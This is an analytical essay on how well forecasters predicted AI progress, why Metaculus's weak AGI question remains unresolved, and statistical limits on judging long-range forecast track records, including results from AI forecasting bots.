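AI revenue, like benchmark scores, grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Events as a whole, however, had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

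Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to other forecasters. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misread low scores. Steady progress tends to multiply a small score, so the same effort that takes a model from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect only 12%.

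In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His finding that nearly everybody underestimated the pace of AI progress supports his own view, and we should allow for that. He does count his own misses, and most of the outcomes are easy to check. The choice of questions matters more, because benchmarks on which scores rose quickly are natural examples for such an article, and forecasters had already underestimated progress on benchmarks before 2023.

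### Forecasts that held up

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that it hasn't had any. Use of AI at work has grown only a little faster than expected. Most panelists thought AI would assist with about 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Some benchmark forecasts were also good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who predicted, about a year ahead, how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends.

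| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
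| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

When the survey opened, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, and it jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model while people were still answering. Respondents forecast 40%, which was almost exactly right. Many LEAP panelists, who forecast months later, expected less than 40% even for a date a year further on.

Half of the survey's forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were among the most optimistic people about the speed of AI. Those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, and if anything were slightly less so. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that people with early AGI dates understand AI better, or that we should believe their dates. A person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think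 that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

The few Metaculus forecasts available for the same kind of question were too high. An early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 65.7% and a lower quartile of 52%, but the result was 40.7%. A later copy shows 42.4%, but it is unclear how close to the deadline that was. Only 15 people had contributed to the first figure and 22 to the second. For 2023, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, and the result was 69.6%.

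Two questions are too few to show that Metaculus now overestimates benchmark progress, but they make it risky to assume that the weak AGI crowd shares the superforecasters' errors. Metaculus's AI forecasters are probably closer in outlook to the 421 survey respondents than to LEAP's economists and policy experts.

### Why weak AGI is late when benchmarks are early

Even if AI has beaten most forecasts, weak AGI has not arrived ahead of two earlier ones. Manifold once gave a median date of October 2025, and in spring 2023 Metaculus gave January 2026. Both dates have passed, and the question was still open in the latest copy.

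The two medians that seem to have failed are mild evidence against the 2023 crowd. An event with a 50% chance of happening by a given date will miss it half the time, and both medians come from the same question, so they don't count as two separate failures. The October 2021 crowd, whose median was 2047, may turn out to have been about 20 years too late. The question can also resolve to a past date, so if somebody shows in 2027 that a model from late 2025 met the criteria, the medians that seem to have failed will look very accurate.

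One explanation is that companies and researchers routinely run benchmarks. A company that launches a model publishes its scores the same day, and independent groups such as Epoch AI rerun the tests, so scoring a FrontierMath forecast takes little extra work. The mathematical olympiad is held every year and already has examiners. For weak AGI, however, someone has to find judges for a long Turing test, run an Atari game under strict conditions, and test the same system on both.

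Metaculus's older questions had this problem on a smaller scale. The review of July 2021 found that some forecasts failed because nobody seemed to have tried the task. Another failed because researchers had met the technical conditions but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question required. The author of many overdue AI questions said at the time that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but he still hadn't eighteen months later. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, a question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

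Routine benchmark results can also be incomplete. The final RE-Bench result in that survey came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But forecasters can overestimate how often results will be missing. Several expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because these suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. The companies published them, and the forecast was 20 points too low.

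But a lack of testing can delay a resolution only once a system exists that would pass. In October 2025 and January 2026, no publicly known model could explore all of Montezuma's Revenge on the required terms. The first promising run seems to be GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026, and even that may not have met the conditions. So those two median dates probably went by without a resolution because AI still couldn't do everything on the list, though the missing tests matter more from now on.

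This is compatible with fast progress on benchmarks, since companies work hardest on what they can sell or advertise. They train models for programming and mathematics, and some employ people to raise particular benchmark scores, but hardly anybody trains a general model to play an Atari game from 1984. A forecaster in 2023 who assumed AI would improve evenly would have underestimated its progress in mathematics and overestimated its progress on Atari games.

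The question also requires four criteria to be met at once, so a forecaster can underestimate the chance of each one and still overestimate the chance of all four. If each criterion had an independent 70% chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24%. A forecaster who gave each criterion 60% but the whole question 50% would make both errors.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but that is not a good reason to raise the 76% for weak AGI before 2030. As before, we can split the 76% into a 90% chance that a capable system exists in time and an 85% chance that the question then resolves with a date before 2030. The record of benchmark forecasts is evidence only about the first number, which has little room to rise. Even if that number should be 97%, the total rises only to 82%. If the crowd has underestimated the trouble of organising and judging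 the tests, and the second number should be 70%, the total falls to 63%.

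## What a track record can show about a single long-range question

Suppose Metaculus had a long list of resolved questions to which its crowd had given a 75% probability, close to its figure for weak AGI before 2030. If far fewer than 75% of those events had happened, we would have good reason to distrust the weak AGI figure too. But no existing list of resolved AI questions is long enough for this test.

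### How many questions it takes

Say that events the crowd puts at 75% really happen only 60% of the time. We want an 80% chance of detecting this error, and no more than a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a well-calibrated crowd. The usual formula gives the number of questions we need:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) / (0.75 − 0.60)]² ≈ 71

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% target. All 71 questions would need to be independent and have forecasts near 75%. Forecasts varied across the 64 yes-or-no AI questions that Metaculus scored in 2023, so this test could use far fewer than 64 of them.

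Ranking two forecasters also takes many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation of 50-question tournaments in which a perfect forecaster lost to a noisier one 24% of the time.

AI questions also share causes. One breakthrough in training methods can settle a dozen of them in the same direction. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information about calibration as this many independent ones:

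n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, 64 questions provide about as much information as 64 / (1 + 63 × 0.1) ≈ 9 independent ones. This is a weak correlation. If two events each have a 75% chance, learning that one has happened raises the chance of the other only to 77.5%. Yet it is enough that a perfectly calibrated crowd that gives each event a 75% chance could easily see as few as 46% of them happen, or all of them.

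Adding questions soon stops helping, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. At that correlation, even a thousand AI questions from the same few years would provide less evidence than 71 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the real figure could be higher. According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting experts think the field's underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 may be one big correlated failure, after which forecasts could go back to normal.

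One way around this is to use Metaculus's record on all topics, which covers far more questions, with outcomes that depend on more varied causes. That sample is large enough, but most of it concerns elections, wars and prices. We have to choose between a lot of evidence about forecasting in general and very little about forecasting AI.

### Resolved date questions are the early ones

Scoring only resolved questions can make it seem that forecasters expected events far too late, even when their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 questions each ask when something will happen, and each forecast spreads its probability evenly over the next 20 years, so every median is ten years away. After five years, about 25 of the events will have happened, all of them before the median.

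Questions about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early only as "yes", which skews any track record compiled before the deadline. If someone in 2028 counts the results of questions about events before 2030, they will find only "yes" answers.

The remedy, as in the 2021 check of Metaculus's questions, is to count the open questions too. We add up the probability that each forecast gave to the event having happened by now:

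expected number = F₁(today) + F₂(today) + … + Fₙ(today)

In the example, each of the 100 forecasts gave 25%, so the expected number of events was 25, which is how many happened. Even if the forecasts are perfect, the count will typically differ from the expected number by about four when the questions are independent. If the correlation between questions is 0.1, the typical difference is about 14, so even a count of 5 or 45 would be only weak evidence against the forecasts.

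The forecasts have to be old and chosen by a rule, such as "one year after the question opened", because forecasters who update will have moved their probability away from dates that have passed. Someone also has to check whether any of the open questions should already have been resolved.

Even the weak AGI question can count toward a record like this. The August 2025 forecast gave about a 41% chance of a date before 26 October 2026. The question was still open on that date, so that part of the forecast has a Brier score of 0.17. If someone later shows that an earlier model qualified, the score rises to 0.35.

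### What the answer in 2030 will tell us

Suppose one forecaster gives weak AGI before 2030 a 75% chance and another gives it 40%. If it happens, the result favours the first forecaster by 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by 0.60/0.25, or 2.4 to 1. Someone who trusted both equally at first would become 65% confident in the first forecaster after a "yes", or 71% confident in the second after a "no". Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about a dozen independent questions with disagreements this large.

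When two forecasters both think an event is unlikely, the expected outcome gives us almost no evidence about which forecast was better. On the 2022 question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, experts said 9% and superforecasters said 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

A single surprise can also reverse a good record. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts of nuclear war from 1997. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had given a 5% chance of a nuclear war within ten years, and other forecasters had given 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. We have only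 one outcome, so we can't tell whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

### Accuracy several years ahead

Most scored forecasts cover weeks or months. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied forecast accuracy over different time spans, notes that few public, scored forecasts look more than about a year ahead.

Old predictions about technology are mostly no use either, as Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains. A forecast from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether that came true. Forecasters rarely stated their confidence, and scoring their predictions afterwards can produce odd results. A 1975 forecast named the antennas that would be in use for deep-space communication in 1985. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy marked it as 13 years wrong because the antennas were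 already there in 1972.

The better evidence comes largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who collected probabilities for well-defined events. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in the 2010s, ordinary participants did no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

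Tetlock's earlier work on political experts covered longer-range forecasts. The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for events one or two years away, and 16 points for events mostly three to five years away. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13% at the longer one. Accuracy was therefore poor at the shorter range and only slightly worse at the longer one.

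The longest test is the one that includes the nuclear war forecasts. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a baseline that always gives the frequency at which such events later happened. The baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

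| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear weapons, baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' scores got worse at longer ranges, but so did the baseline's, because more of the events happen over a longer period. On questions about borders, the forecasters beat the baseline by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only about a tenth at 25. On questions about nuclear weapons, they were still clearly ahead at 25 years. Averaging people's forecasts improved the scores most at the longest range, which is encouraging for a site like Metaculus that combines many forecasts.

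A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. On nuclear questions, as the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, specialists' scores fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no real advantage over other forecasters.

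The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the two subjects differ because a country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a bomb, and specialists know to look for these, while borders change in many ways, each with its own local history.

AI progress may be more like the spread of nuclear weapons than like border changes, since it depends heavily on a few things that people can track, such as computing power and investment. But these results only weakly support forecasts about a date like 2030. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly, and they attribute the forecasters' success partly to easy questions in a calm period. The forecasters also got much of their credit for sorting countries, for example by giving Pakistan a higher probability than Taiwan. A single AGI question involves no sorting, and a forecaster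 who is excellent at telling likely events from unlikely ones may still be wrong about the date by ten years.

### Whether AI forecasters can help

On 5 September 2026, a bot became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, had built the winning bot in under 150 hours. It beat hundreds of entrants on questions about topics such as oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak.

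Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to the AI 41% of the time. That is compatible with parity but doesn't prove it, because a test with too little data would also miss a real difference. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical model to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions.

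Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. The paper's more worrying complaint is that ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price on some questions. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

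*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given. At least 442 did worse, and none did better after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because 527 tests at the 5% level would produce about 26 winners by luck even if nobody had any skill. An AI that mostly repeats the market price can score very well without adding any information to it. If such a system forecast weak AGI, it would probably repeat Metaculus's probability.

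None of these tests comes close to three years. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. In Lu's study of older models, the average question resolved 38 days after the forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that most of the questions resolved by then had the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

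Some of the skill in short-range forecasting should carry over to the weak AGI question. Good short-range forecasters read the resolution criteria, look up how often similar things have happened, and don't overreact to headlines, and these habits are useful here too. But people and bots get good at monthly questions partly by seeing hundreds of results, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI milestones three or four years away.

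The usual forecasting methods may also work poorly for AI. Forecasters normally start from past frequencies and adjust a little, which works well when next year resembles last year. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, shortly before it apparently did. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that assumption implies.

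Forecasters who have proven more accurate don't always give a different long-range forecast. In 1997 the nuclear specialists forecast the next 25 years more accurately than the other forecasters did, but they gave a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century, and the others gave 42%.

AI could eventually make long-range forecasting much easier to study. Researchers could train a model only on text from before, say, 2015, then ask it about the following ten years and score its forecasts immediately. The outcomes of AI questions from that decade would still share causes, however. Companies already do something similar by limiting the news that a bot can look up, but that isn't a clean test if the underlying model learned the outcomes in training.

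Better forecasters might also become much more confident, in either direction. Sports leagues try to keep matches uncertain, so even a perfect analyst can't do much better than the odds. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that long-range questions about AI may instead involve very little pure chance. If so, a probability near 75% mostly reflects what forecasters don't know, and someone who understood AI well enough might say 97% or 10%. Chance probably matters more for the weak AGI question, because the result also depends on whether anyone runs the tests.

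### How to check an AGI forecast

The following steps would work for any published figure, although for AGI the data is thin at almost every one.

1. Find matching questions. They should come from the same site, use the same method of combining forecasts, and ask when an AI system will first do something that somebody has to test. Choose them before looking at the results, and include the ones that are still open.

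2. Compare the forecasts with a simple rule on the same questions. For a benchmark score, the rule could be to extend the trend. For a first achievement, it could be a constant yearly chance based on how often similar questions have resolved in the past. Economists do this routinely. Dixon, in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, tests British economic forecasts up to ten years ahead against several such rules, including one that assumes no change. A Brier score of 0.03 sounds excellent, but the nuclear forecasters' 0.03 at five years was no better than their baseline.

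3. Separate the scores by how far ahead the forecasts looked, and follow the same questions from one distance to the next, so that a change in difficulty doesn't look like a change in skill. For weak AGI before 2030, the forecasts that matter most are those made about three years ahead, where Metaculus's 2023 figures covered only one AI question.

4. Write down what should happen first. Suppose that a forecaster gives weak AGI before 2030 a 76% chance. If it is coming, she thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI will explore all of Montezuma's Revenge under the required conditions by the end of 2027. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 40% chance. She should then expect this milestone with a probability of 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.40 ≈ 70%. If it happens, her forecast for weak AGI rises to 0.608/0.704 ≈ 86%, and if it doesn't, her forecast falls to 0.152/0.296 ≈ 51%.

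Milestones can also distinguish between forecasters who give the same probability for different reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have the bomb in ten years. One thinks the regime will probably collapse but would almost certainly build a bomb if it survived, and the other thinks the reverse. Within a few years, events would show which forecaster had the better reasons. Forecasters could check the two parts of a weak AGI forecast in the same way, by tracking whether a capable system exists and whether it has been properly demonstrated.

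5. Check that the numbers fit together, both across related questions and over time. If the yearly risk of an event is constant, a 20% chance in 5 years means 36% in 10 years and 67% in 25. Most of the nuclear and border forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their probabilities too slowly after that, and the nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate on their subject, came closest to the formula.

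The Metaculus curve from October 2026 roughly passes this check. Excluding the probability it puts on past dates, it gives a 31% chance of weak AGI by 3 September 2027. At a constant rate, that would become 75% by 2030, but the curve gives 67%. The crowd therefore expects the yearly chance of arrival to fall if nothing has happened by September 2027. That is reasonable if a long wait would show that the tests are harder to pass, or to organise, than forecasters had thought.
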